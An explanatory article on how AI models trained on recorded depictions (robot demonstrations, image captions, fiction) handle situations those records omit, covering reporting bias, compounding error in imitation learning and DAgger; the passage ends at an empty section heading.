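# How models trained on depictions behave in situations the depictions never show

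## Training on records of events, and the states the records lack

Most current AI models learn from records of events. A chatbot's language model learns from text, a video model from footage, and a robot arm's controller often from logs of a person steering the arm. People made nearly all of these records for a purpose, such as telling a story or teaching a robot a job. They tended to start recording when something interesting was about to happen and stop once it had. As a result, some situations appear thousands of times and others hardly ever, in proportions unlike those of ordinary life. A model in use can still encounter situations the records lack. Researchers in robotics, video generation and language modelling have each had to ask how a model behaves in those situations, and whether adding them to its training changes the behaviour.

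A *depiction* is any record of events that developers use to train a model, such as a story, article, transcript, video clip or log of robot movements. A *demonstration* is a depiction of someone doing a task, recorded so that a model can copy the actions.

Suppose an operator steers a robot arm by remote control to put a cup on a shelf, repeats this 200 times, and stops each recording at the moment the cup stands on the shelf. This is a realistic amount of data. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained robot controllers on up to 200 recordings of a single job, picking up a green ball and putting it in a basket. Those recordings averaged 17 seconds at 30 frames a second, so 200 of them last a little under an hour and contain about 100,000 frames.

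### How the models learn

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "she put the cup on the", the words "shelf" and "table" should get high probabilities and "of" almost none. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network computes these probabilities across a very large body of text. The training program compares them with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more probable. In post-training, developers train the network further on questions, answers and instructions, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. To write, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to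 the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The model therefore bases later predictions partly on its own output, including any mistakes in it.

Robots can learn to copy in much the same way. A *policy* is a rule that maps what has been observed to the next action. For the cup robot, it is a network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs target angles for the joints. As Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the operator looks at the scene and chooses an action at each time step, and the software stores the scene and the action as a pair for the training set. The full sequence of pairs from one attempt is a *trajectory*. *Behaviour cloning* splits the trajectories into separate pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the network until its action in each recorded state is close to the operator's.

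The cup policy does well in this training if it lowers and closes the gripper where the operator did. The score covers only states that the operator, not the network, brought the arm into, so it doesn't measure what the network would do in any other state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Physical AI* that low copying error does not guarantee that the robot will finish the job.

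A *world model* predicts what will be observed next, often as video. During training, the network predicts the next frame of a recorded clip, and the program adjusts the network according to the difference between the predicted and actual frames. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes models that take the robot's current action as an input from those that don't, such as ordinary video predictors. Some roboticists use the name only for models that take the action into account. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, follows this usage and does not count a model merely because its videos look plausible, though it acknowledges that the looser usage is common. Given a picture of the gripper holding the cup over the shelf and the command to open, a world model for the cup robot would draw the cup coming to rest. Developers use such predictions to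 compare possible actions before the robot moves and to test policies without hardware, so a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong decision.

### An output in every state

All of these networks produce output even when a situation lies outside their records. Older language models counted word sequences in a body of text, so a sequence that never occurred had a count of zero. A neural network instead learns a function, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this function gives probabilities even for sequences that were absent from training. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a high probability marks a continuation as typical, not necessarily correct.

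A robot arm also has to produce an output in states its training records lack. If its controller sends commands 30 times a second, the network must supply a target each time, whether the cup is on the table or in pieces on the floor. The arm stands still only if training has made that the network's output for the current image. Similarly, a chatbot can write that it does not know, but only if training has made that a likely continuation of the text. Engineers can add a separate alarm for unfamiliar states. Gao and colleagues describe a method that trains several policies and asks a human for help when their proposed actions disagree, since disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar state. The method is limited by how well disagreement identifies those states.

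A network's behaviour in an uncovered state therefore depends on *generalisation*, which is how the function fitted to the recorded states extends beyond them. A policy needs some generalisation even to do the recorded job, because no camera image repeats exactly. But the 200 clips don't determine what the policy does in many other states, such as when a cup has fallen over on the table. If the fallen cup looks enough like an upright one, the arm might go back and grasp it. Or the arm might continue to the shelf with an empty gripper, because in every clip an arm in that position continues to the shelf. The training score does not favour either behaviour.

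### What the clips leave out

An *undepicted state* is a situation that is absent or very rare in a model's training records but can occur in use. The *coverage* of the records is the range of situations they contain. The cup clips may cover a fair spread of starting positions on the table, but they never show a dropped cup, a gripper that has closed on air, a cup that is already on the shelf when the arm starts up, or the minute after the cup is placed.

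The dropped cup is a case of *failure and recovery*. To get it onto the shelf, the robot needs movements the operator never had to make, such as reaching lower and gripping a cup that lies on its side. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) describes real cases in which a robot missed a grasp or dropped an object and then faced a recovery problem that its demonstrations did not include. Dataset builders often discard failed attempts, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data. Keeping them would not close the gap, because skilled operators seldom fail. *RaC* (2025) argues that, for this reason, recording additional full demonstrations by experts still leaves failure states thinly covered. Another clean placement of the cup, for example, would mostly repeat what the first 200 show.

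The policy's own small mistakes can lead it into states missing from its training data. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of one of its models, describes common ones: the gripper lands slightly off, misses its grasp or knocks something over. The scene then differs a little from the training data, which makes a bigger mistake more likely, a process roboticists call compounding error.

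The minute after the robot places the cup belongs to the *aftermath*, the state after the main event of a task or story, whether it went well or badly. *Follow-through* is the routine work that remains at that point. For the robot, it means drawing the arm back without tipping the cup, checking that the cup stands firmly, and reporting the result accurately. For a language model that works on software, it means testing and documenting a repair after writing it. Every cup clip ends before any of this. Unless another part of the system switches the arm off, the policy has to supply an action for an image like the last frame of every clip.

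A robot can complete a task and then undo it. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* mentions a drawer task in which a later grasp pushed the drawer closed. Tests can miss such reversals. The software in that project ended each run as soon as the goal condition held, although its designers had intended to require the condition to last for 300 steps. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) has a stricter standard for stacking blocks, requiring the stack to stay stable for at least three seconds after the gripper has let go and withdrawn.

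In the remaining case, the cup is already on the shelf and the right act is to do nothing. All 200 clips show a cup on the table and the arm going to get it. The recordings may well include moments when the arm is still. Cowling's demonstrations, for example, open with a median of about 2.8 seconds before the operator moves. But those frames show a motionless arm with the job still to do, so they give no guidance about a job that is already done. Cowling notes that some dataset builders even filter out idle moments because policies can learn to reproduce them.

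### Absent, rare, or present only in pretraining

Anyone who claims that a state is missing has to specify which records lack it. If the cup policy starts from random weights and trains only on the 200 clips, a dropped cup is *absent from all training data*, and a sensible response to one would have to come from generalisation.

Suppose instead that in a single clip the operator fumbled, toppled the cup, stood it up again and carried on. Toppled cups are then *rare*, appearing for a few seconds in nearly an hour of recordings. The data includes the right action, but it hardly affects the training score. Training on that clip more often might help, although one example gives the network little basis for handling other toppled cups.

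Many policies, however, begin as large networks that developers have already trained on other robots and other jobs. Dropped objects may then be *present in pretraining but absent from the task demonstrations*. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) designed their training around this possibility, pretraining on over 10,000 hours of varied robot data and then training on smaller, carefully chosen datasets for particular jobs. They reasoned that high-quality data rarely contain mistakes and so cannot teach recovery, while lower-quality data alone do not teach the policy to work efficiently. A policy trained on both should imitate the clean demonstrations where it can and still be able to recover when something goes wrong.

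They present this as an intuition, and it can fail because the later training on clean clips may weaken what the policy learned in pretraining. When such a policy mishandles a dropped cup, it may have lost a recovery it once had, or it may never have learned one. The first explanation doesn't apply to a policy trained only on the 200 clips, because it had no pretraining.

Pretraining data can also cover a situation only in part. Web pictures and household videos show plenty of fallen cups, but Gao and colleagues point out that such sources don't include commands for a robot's joints. A network may recognise a fallen cup but have no record of what an arm should do about it.

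It is hard to show that a language model's training data never depicts a situation. One person can watch the cup clips in an hour, but Jurafsky and Martin put the training text of Llama 3.1 405B at over 15 trillion tokens, and almost any situation probably turns up somewhere in that much text. A claim that a state is undepicted is therefore usually a claim that it is rare in the training text, or missing from the narrower data used in post-training.

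### Observing a failure and changing the data

If the cup policy drops the cup, carries its empty gripper to the shelf and opens it there, watching the failure is not enough to identify the cause. The clips contain no dropped cups, which may be why it failed. It could also be that the wrist camera has a poor view of the gripper, the network trained too briefly, or the room is darker than it was during recording, as happened in Cowling's tests. Even for a single missed grasp, Gao and colleagues list several possible causes, including an outdated estimate of the cup's position and a command that arrived late.

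A model's success in a state missing from its training records does not by itself show why it succeeded. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a driving policy that strayed off the road in a simulator, steered back and resumed its route. The author confirmed that the project's recordings of recoveries were made after the policy was trained, so it had not learned from them. The author classed the episode as a qualitative observation and claimed no mechanism.

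A *data intervention* is an experiment that changes what the training data show, keeps everything else as equal as possible, and measures the change in behaviour. For the cup, an experimenter could train one policy on the 200 clips plus 50 more clean placements, train a second on the 200 clips plus 50 recoveries from dropped cups, and then start both from the same dropped cups. Without the extra clean placements, the second policy would have more data as well as different data. *RoboFailAtlas* follows this plan. It trains two policies from the same starting policy, with matched amounts of additional operator data and matched training budgets. One gets demonstrations from normal starts, and the other gets corrections from failures that the starting policy actually reached. *EgoRecovery* (2026) tests policies from failed positions that resemble those in the recovery data without repeating them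 exactly, which makes it harder for a policy to pass by replaying a memorised correction.

Experimenters can also test the effect of depictions by removing them. Cowling trained one type of policy on the same demonstrations with and without the idle seconds at the start, to find out whether those seconds kept the arm from ever moving. The comparison is unusually direct, but the idle seconds were not the only difference between the two sets of models. They ran on different days, and their random starting points did not always match. Cutting the idle seconds also removed 17% of all frames while the number of training steps stayed fixed, so the network trained on each remaining frame more often.

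A fixed training budget causes a worse problem in *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures. *LEAF* mixed failed attempts, labelled as failures, with successful ones, so each failed attempt took training time from a successful one. The paper therefore does not say whether the added failures or the reduced training on successes affected performance. Failed attempts also differ from recoveries, because they show the missing state together with an action that did not work. Physical Intelligence observes that a policy that only copies its own past behaviour will keep making the same mistakes.

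If adding clips of recoveries from dropped cups improves the cup policy more than adding the same number of clean placements, the content of the added clips caused the difference. The lack of such clips may still have been only part of the original problem, since practice at regrasping might also compensate for a badly placed camera. That explanation is much less plausible if the original policy, with the same camera and gripper, works reliably in the states its clips did show.

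## What writers, camera operators and dataset builders leave out

The operator in the cup example stops each recording once the cup is on the shelf, because further footage would only show it standing there. Writers and photographers leave things out for similar reasons, so their records tend to lack the same things. Because these omissions follow a pattern, they can remain however much data is collected, whereas a large enough collection would fill gaps left at random.

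### Why people leave out the obvious

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about or record them. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow unspoken rules, including the *maxim of quantity*, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses this maxim to explain why programs that learn about the world by counting statements in text reach odd conclusions. One such program extracted almost a million statements that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

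To show the size of the gap, Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases in a Google collection based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times, although everyone breathes and blinks and very few people commit murder. "Was late" appears 368,922 times, about 15 times as often as "was on time".

People leave out what the listener can work out. Gordon and Van Durme note that nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because paying for a book means you own it. Someone who crashes a car may well add that it was a write-off, since a crash can end in several ways. Writers therefore leave out an aftermath unless it was uncertain. A written account of the cup job would probably mention a cup that fell off the shelf but not one that stayed there.

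Writers also prefer what interests readers, which can be failure or success depending on the subject. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. But "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. Crashes and wins are the notable outcomes, so writers underreport safe landings and ordinary defeats.

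A simple formula describes the distortion. Let *p*(*s*) be how often a situation *s* happens, and let *w*(*s*) be the average number of records of each occurrence that people make and dataset builders keep. Then

share of *s* in the records = *p*(*s*) × *w*(*s*) ÷ (the sum of *p* × *w* over all situations).

The records show situations in their real-world proportions only if *w* is the same for every situation. Dividing Gordon and Van Durme's phrase counts by their crash counts gives about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. These are very rough values of *w*, because the crash counts cover one country in one year and the web pages aren't limited to that country or year.

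If a developer collects ten times as many records in the same way, the *w* values stay in the same proportions, so the shares stay just as distorted. But the number of examples of a rare situation grows tenfold, unless its *w* is zero. More data can therefore help a model that only needs enough examples of something, but not one that has to learn how common it is from how often it appears.

### Whether larger language models recover what text omits

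Colour is a convenient test, because people know the colours of common objects and seldom write them down. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with text. In Google's corpus of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". As Grice's maxim predicts, writers put a colour word before about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and before about 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars.

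The predictions of language models of the time were closer to the text than to the workers' ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the best model named that colour 42.9% of the time, slightly less often than a method that just counted phrases. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) also tested shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better.

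Those models were small, and the result did not hold for colour in much larger ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the 521 objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 named the typical colour of 82.3% of single-colour objects and Google's PaLM 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for phrase counts. Larger versions of GPT-3 matched the human ratings more closely, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off, a pattern that memorised word pairs can't explain.

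Models can learn from text that bananas are yellow even when the text keeps mentioning green ones. Gordon and Van Durme had already listed some ways a model could learn such facts from text. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may use longer passages, or may learn what words like "most" imply, but they did not test either explanation.

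The prompt was also about the colour that "most" objects of a kind have. A model that answers correctly can give the typical colour when prompted this way. But ordinary prose has no such prompt, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting "green" as often as writers use it. So even a model that can state what usually happens could, by default, write about what people usually report.

Events are harder for language models than colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) measured the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". On average, the models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 96% of pairs where the other sentence described something impossible, but in only 78% where it described something unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his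 nanny. Human ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100% and 95% of these pairs, respectively.

Part of the difference has nothing to do with likelihood. A laptop can't buy anything, so the verb is enough to identify the odd sentence, whereas both a boy and a nanny can tutor. Kauf and colleagues tested this with 395 pairs of sentences in which a person acts on an object and the odd version is unlikely but possible, such as an actor winning a battle instead of an award. The models averaged 89% and people 99%, so the gap between them shrank but did not close. Reporting bias would make unlikely events harder for models than impossible ones, since people rarely write about impossible events but often write about unlikely ones. The experiment can't confirm that cause, because it compared kinds of sentence without changing the training text. Larger models did better on unlikely events,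 and the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached 84% on pairs like the one about the boy and the nanny. All five models date from 2023 or earlier.

### What captions omit

Video can record mundane actions that writers leave out. A film of someone entering a room shows them blinking and breathing without anyone deciding to mention it, which is why Gordon and Van Durme suggested sampling video to learn about such actions. But a person still decides when to start and stop filming, and models that connect pictures with language learn from captions, which people write under the same unspoken rules as any other text.

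Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used those rules to predict four things that captions leave out: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before the picture or will happen after it. Nobody writes under a photo of a boy throwing a ball that the ball will come down, because that is too obvious and the photo contains no evidence of it. People also don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat. For the same reasons, a caption for a picture of the shelved cup would probably not mention that the table is now empty or that the arm has nothing left to do.

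Kamath and colleagues searched several caption collections for relevant keywords, then checked samples by hand to discard false matches such as "right of way". In LAION-2B, a collection of captions from the web, they estimate that 0.1% of captions describe relative position, 0.1% describe something absent and 0.2% describe whether something happens before or after something else. Counts are more common, at 1.7%, but the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

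They then tested OpenCLIP models, which are trained on LAION to match pictures to captions. When choosing between "before" and "after" captions, the standard English-trained versions scored 52% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. On relative position they scored 26% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. On absence they scored about 12%, well below the 25% from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not". The models did much better at counting, which the captions mention more often, although the pictures in the counting test came from LAION itself.

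To test whether scale helps, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, amount of data and length of training. More computation did not improve scores on position or on before and after, and it barely improved scores on absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

Some commercial models scored far higher. OpenAI's o1 got 65% on absence and 97% on before and after. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so these scores do not show what current systems can do. They also do not settle whether scale helps, because the companies do not publish their training data and may have deliberately collected the missing kinds of description. The evidence against scale applies to adding more captions of the same kind.

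This seems to conflict with the colour studies, where scale did help. Kamath and colleagues argue that colours are easier because they combine in a regular way. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can assemble a rare pairing from common parts, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. If this explanation is right, scale should help most where a missing situation resembles well-covered ones, and least where each case looks different. The aftermaths of different tasks seem to belong to the second group.

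The most direct evidence on why captions lack these descriptions comes from an experiment by Kamath and colleagues, who paid people to caption 100 pictures from COCO, a widely used collection, under four sets of instructions. One set was COCO's original, which told annotators to "not describe things that might have happened in the future or past". Two came from newer datasets, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, and asked for counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information.

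| Share of captions that mention | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |
| Absence | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Counts | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |

The pictures were the same each time, so apart from chance variation between participants, the differences come from the instructions. People describe what is absent or what comes next when someone asks them to. Asking for counts and positions had almost no effect on how often they described what came before or after the pictured moment. In a separate test, people required to write longer captions mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

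Kamath and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 further on two sets of about 26,000 examples each. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with ordinary examples, and to 54.4% with a set in which 39% of the examples were about counting. The content of the data made the difference, but the gain was modest. The counting examples came from an existing dataset, not from the newly instructed captions, and covered the numbers two to ten, the same range as the test. Kamath and colleagues did not run a matching experiment for before and after, the omission from captions closest to a missing aftermath.

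Asking a model to write the missing descriptions does not guarantee correct ones. GPT-4 wrote much of the data for LLaVA-1.5 and was asked to include counts and positions. Number words appear more often in that data than in COCO, but after the hand check, the estimated share of descriptions with correct counts was lower, at 6.0% compared with 10.4% for COCO.

### How stories end

Fiction should contain plenty of failure, since a plot needs trouble. Human writers let things end badly fairly often, but language models have done this much less often.

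Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent, lesser-known films. They had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each from the film's genre and a reworded title and opening. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the synopses by *story arc*, the path of the main character's fortunes. Those fortunes fell gradually in 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. They fell, rose and fell again in 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's, and rose gradually in 4.4% and 13.0%. More than half of GPT-4's synopses followed a single arc, in which the character gets into trouble and finds a way out. That arc was also the most common among the human synopses, so GPT-4 exaggerated an existing preference. The two sets differed most in their second halves, where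 GPT-4's synopses were calmer and more cheerful.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The plot hardly varied between countries, although the national symbols did. In the typical American story, a woman returns from the city to her small home town, learns that the community is struggling, organises an event that revives it, and decides to stay. The study is good evidence that the model's stories are alike, but weaker evidence of how far they differ from human fiction, because it had no matching set of human stories. Its one short prompt, which asked for a "potential" Norwegian or Angolan story, may also have invited clichés.

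Somewhat newer models also favor good outcomes. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models, including GPT-5, to plan a story by choosing 20 features from a list of 200. The models chose positive turns of events about twice as often as they would have by chance. Jung and colleagues point out that models may behave differently when they write a story than when they choose features from a list.

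Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, compared 200 stories from an internet forum with 4,400 that eight models wrote from matching prompts. A language model judged whether each protagonist's story reached *closure*, meaning a clear resolution that settles the questions about the character. Most model-written protagonists got closure, while most human-written ones did not. Closure was the only one of the study's eight character features on which the typical human and model stories differed. Larger and smaller models gave nearly identical results.

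The tendency is inconsistent. When Brei and colleagues ran the same prompt three times on the same model, the closure label was rarely the same all three times. The automatic judge was also less reliable than the human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The models tested, which include GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral, are well behind current ones.

A story can settle every question and end there without showing the aftermath, such as people washing up after the festival. Stories that leave questions open usually end even earlier. These studies establish that models have favoured resolved and happy endings, but they do not measure how much routine life either kind of author depicts after the main event.

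### Separating the corpus from post-training

A model's tendency to write happy endings could come from the pretraining text or from post-training. Tian and colleagues suspected that it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. They suggested that this pushes the model towards a positive and helpful tone. They could not test this because their comparison included GPT-4 only after post-training.

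*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) could examine the stages separately because the developers of the open model OLMo published versions from before, during and after post-training. Li and colleagues cut human stories off at several points, had each version of the 32-billion-parameter model continue them, and used a classifier to label the main emotion in every sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the classifier labelled about 20% of sentences in the original human endings as conflict, compared with about 47% in the pretrained model's continuations and about 7.5% in the final model's. Neutral sentences showed the opposite pattern, with 29% in the human text, 13% in the pretrained model's continuations and 45% in the final model's.

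On this measure, conflict was above the human level in the pretrained model. Li and colleagues think the excess reflects an abundance of emotionally charged genres in web text, which would fit Gordon and Van Durme's examples of murders and plane crashes. The calm came from post-training, which reduced conflict to below the human level. Sadness and loss stayed fairly stable after the first stage, so post-training did not suppress everything unpleasant.

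The pretrained model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions were also instructed to continue it, so the prompt may explain some of the change in conflict at that first stage. The overshoot may also be particular to OLMo, the only model that ended up far below the human level. Li and colleagues compared three other model families before and after post-training, combining conflict with surprise and curiosity. On the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share also fell, from between 55% and 68% to between 33% and 39%, which brought all three closer to the human figure of about 41%.

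Li and colleagues did not vary the post-training data, so they can't identify which part of it makes the stories calmer. One possible cause is the *reward model*, a network that scores a model's answers during post-training. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models do significantly worse at picking the better of two stories when a person wrote the better one and a model wrote the other. This suggests that reward models favor model-written stories, and training on their scores would reinforce whatever those stories have in common. Li and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to the preference data used in post-training rather than to the pretraining text. Neither finding is specifically about story endings.

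A model's usual output is therefore a poor guide to what its pretraining text lacked. GPT-4 almost never wrote a story of steady decline, though its pretraining text presumably contained a great many. Post-training can make a model unlikely to write such stories.

### What dataset builders discard

Dataset builders select from what people have already chosen to record, and they leave out more. COCO's rule against describing the past or future in captions is an unusually explicit example. Builders of robotics datasets who discard failed attempts have a good reason to do so.

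Suppose operators grasp the cup by its rim 100 times and by its body 100 times. The rim grasp holds 60 times and the body grasp 95 times. If the builder keeps only the successes, 155 clips remain, and a policy that copies them in proportion will use the rim grasp 39% of the time instead of 50%. The filter improves the policy's choices, but every rim grasp in the remaining clips holds, so the clips don't show that this grasp is riskier. The filter also removes the 45 clips in which the cup slips, along with anything the operators did next. Ten times as many attempts with the same filter would yield about 1,550 clips and still no slips. In the formula above, *w* is zero for a slip, however much data is collected.

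Cutting the clips at the moment of success also removes the aftermath. Builders do this mostly to save money. Filming for another 17 seconds after a 17-second clip would double the operator's time and the storage without adding a new placement. A builder with a fixed budget gets more variety by resetting the scene and recording another attempt.

Text goes through a comparable filter before any dataset builder sees it, because people mostly publish finished work. For *Tell Me a Story*, one of the collections that Li and colleagues used, 28 writers produced drafts, received comments from their peers, revised, and needed a workshop leader's approval before a story could enter the collection. StoryStar, another of their sources, is a website that publishes stories without review, but its contributors presumably still post the version they want people to read. Readers of published code likewise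 see the lines that work, but usually not the failed attempts or the moment when the programmer noticed they had failed.

Some wrong turns do survive in text, however, in version histories, bug reports and forum threads, and developers can add more by training on search traces that include mistakes. The work behind a finished piece is therefore usually rare in a language model's training data rather than absent. A robot policy trained only on successful clips has no comparable record of mistakes to learn from.

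## How small errors carry an imitator into unfamiliar states

Compounding error, in which small mistakes lead to bigger ones, arises because a robot policy's actions affect what it observes next. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Researchers call a mismatch between training inputs and the inputs in use *covariate shift*, and a policy's own behaviour causes part of this shift.

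Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from screenshots of a person driving around a track. The program soon drove off the road because its errors compounded. A small steering error moved the car off the centre of the road, where the screenshots looked unlike most of the training data. The program steered worse there, and the car drifted to the edge, where the person had almost never driven. Bagnell rules out the usual explanations, since even a simple linear model could predict the person's steering well, its error on recordings kept out of training was close to its training error, and a very large amount of extra data did not help.

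### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how large the total damage can become. The *horizon*, *T*, is the number of steps in the task. The *per-step error*, *ε*, is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. A test on held-out recordings estimates this number. Each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy's extra cost would be at most *εT*. The bound for a policy that copies is instead

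expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + *εT*².

The square is easy to explain if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a demonstrated state and *ε* applies. It has *T* chances to make that first mistake, so the probability of making one is at most *εT*. After the mistake, *ε* no longer applies, because it only measures mistakes in demonstrated states. In the worst case, the policy does everything wrong from then on and incurs a penalty of 1 for each remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying *εT* by *T* gives *εT*².

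Suppose a policy has a probability *ε* = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task, and each step off course adds 1 to the cost. If the policy never recovers from a mistake, the probability that it is off course at step *t* is 1 − 0.999<sup>*t*</sup>. Summing this over all 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 4.9. The bound is 10 because it counts every mistake as 100 steps off course, even one made near the end.

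Now suppose the policy recovers from each mistake, losing only five steps, including the mistake itself. It makes 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average, so it loses an average of about 0.5 steps per attempt.

| Expected cost | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.001, never recovers | 4.9 | 368 |
| *ε* = 0.0001, never recovers | 0.5 | 48 |
| *ε* = 0.001, recovers within 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.0 |

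Over 100 steps, quick recovery helps as much as making a tenth as many mistakes, and over 1,000 steps it helps far more. A 17-second cup clip at 30 commands a second has about 500 steps, so robot tasks fall within this range. Bagnell suggests reading *T* as how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

A test on held-out demonstrations would give the policies in the first and third rows the same score, because they have the same *ε*.

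The worst case occurs in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and takes its own previous output as input. With the same *ε* and *T* as above, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous output.

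More clean demonstrations can lower *ε*, but they contain little about recovery. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained by copying with a system that plans its way out of mistakes, using a world model trained on demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The planner did better across 12 object-handling tasks, and giving the copying policies roughly five to ten times as many demonstrations did not close the gap. However, the planner also practised in the environment and used extra computation to choose each action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning about recovery.

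### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's paper introduced *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, which fills the gap with on-policy data, meaning data from the states that the policy itself reaches. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and store the states it reaches.
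3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The demonstrator's answers in step 3 go into the dataset but do not steer the robot. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, it keeps drifting, and the demonstrator's answers add examples of how to steer back. In early rounds, the demonstrator can take control part of the time, because a poor first policy may reach many states that later policies never will.

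After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *uT*, Ross and colleagues guarantee that at least one of the policies satisfies

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + *uTε* + a constant.

In this formula, *ε* is the error that the best single policy makes on the states gathered during training, including those that the learned policies reached. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the example with five-step recoveries, *u* is 5 and the middle term is 5 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, as when the robot drops a cup and it shatters, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the middle term then grows with the square of *T* again. DAgger can teach a policy to recover only from situations that the demonstrator could have recovered from.

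The method also needs a demonstrator who can label any state the policy reaches. That was easy in Ross and colleagues' experiments with Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program. It is harder for a person, who has to keep naming steering angles for a car that does not respond to them. The guarantee assumes that a single policy can fit all the collected labels. If none can, *ε* stays large and the bound is of little use.

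Bagnell reports that ordinary copying led to three or four failures per lap in the driving game, while DAgger quickly reached almost none with the same number of labelled examples. This is a data intervention, since the two methods differed in which states their data covered. It is good evidence that the missing states caused the crashes, at least for a simple driving program in a game. Later researchers have adapted DAgger to language agents and to collecting examples of robot recoveries.

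### When copying avoids the penalty

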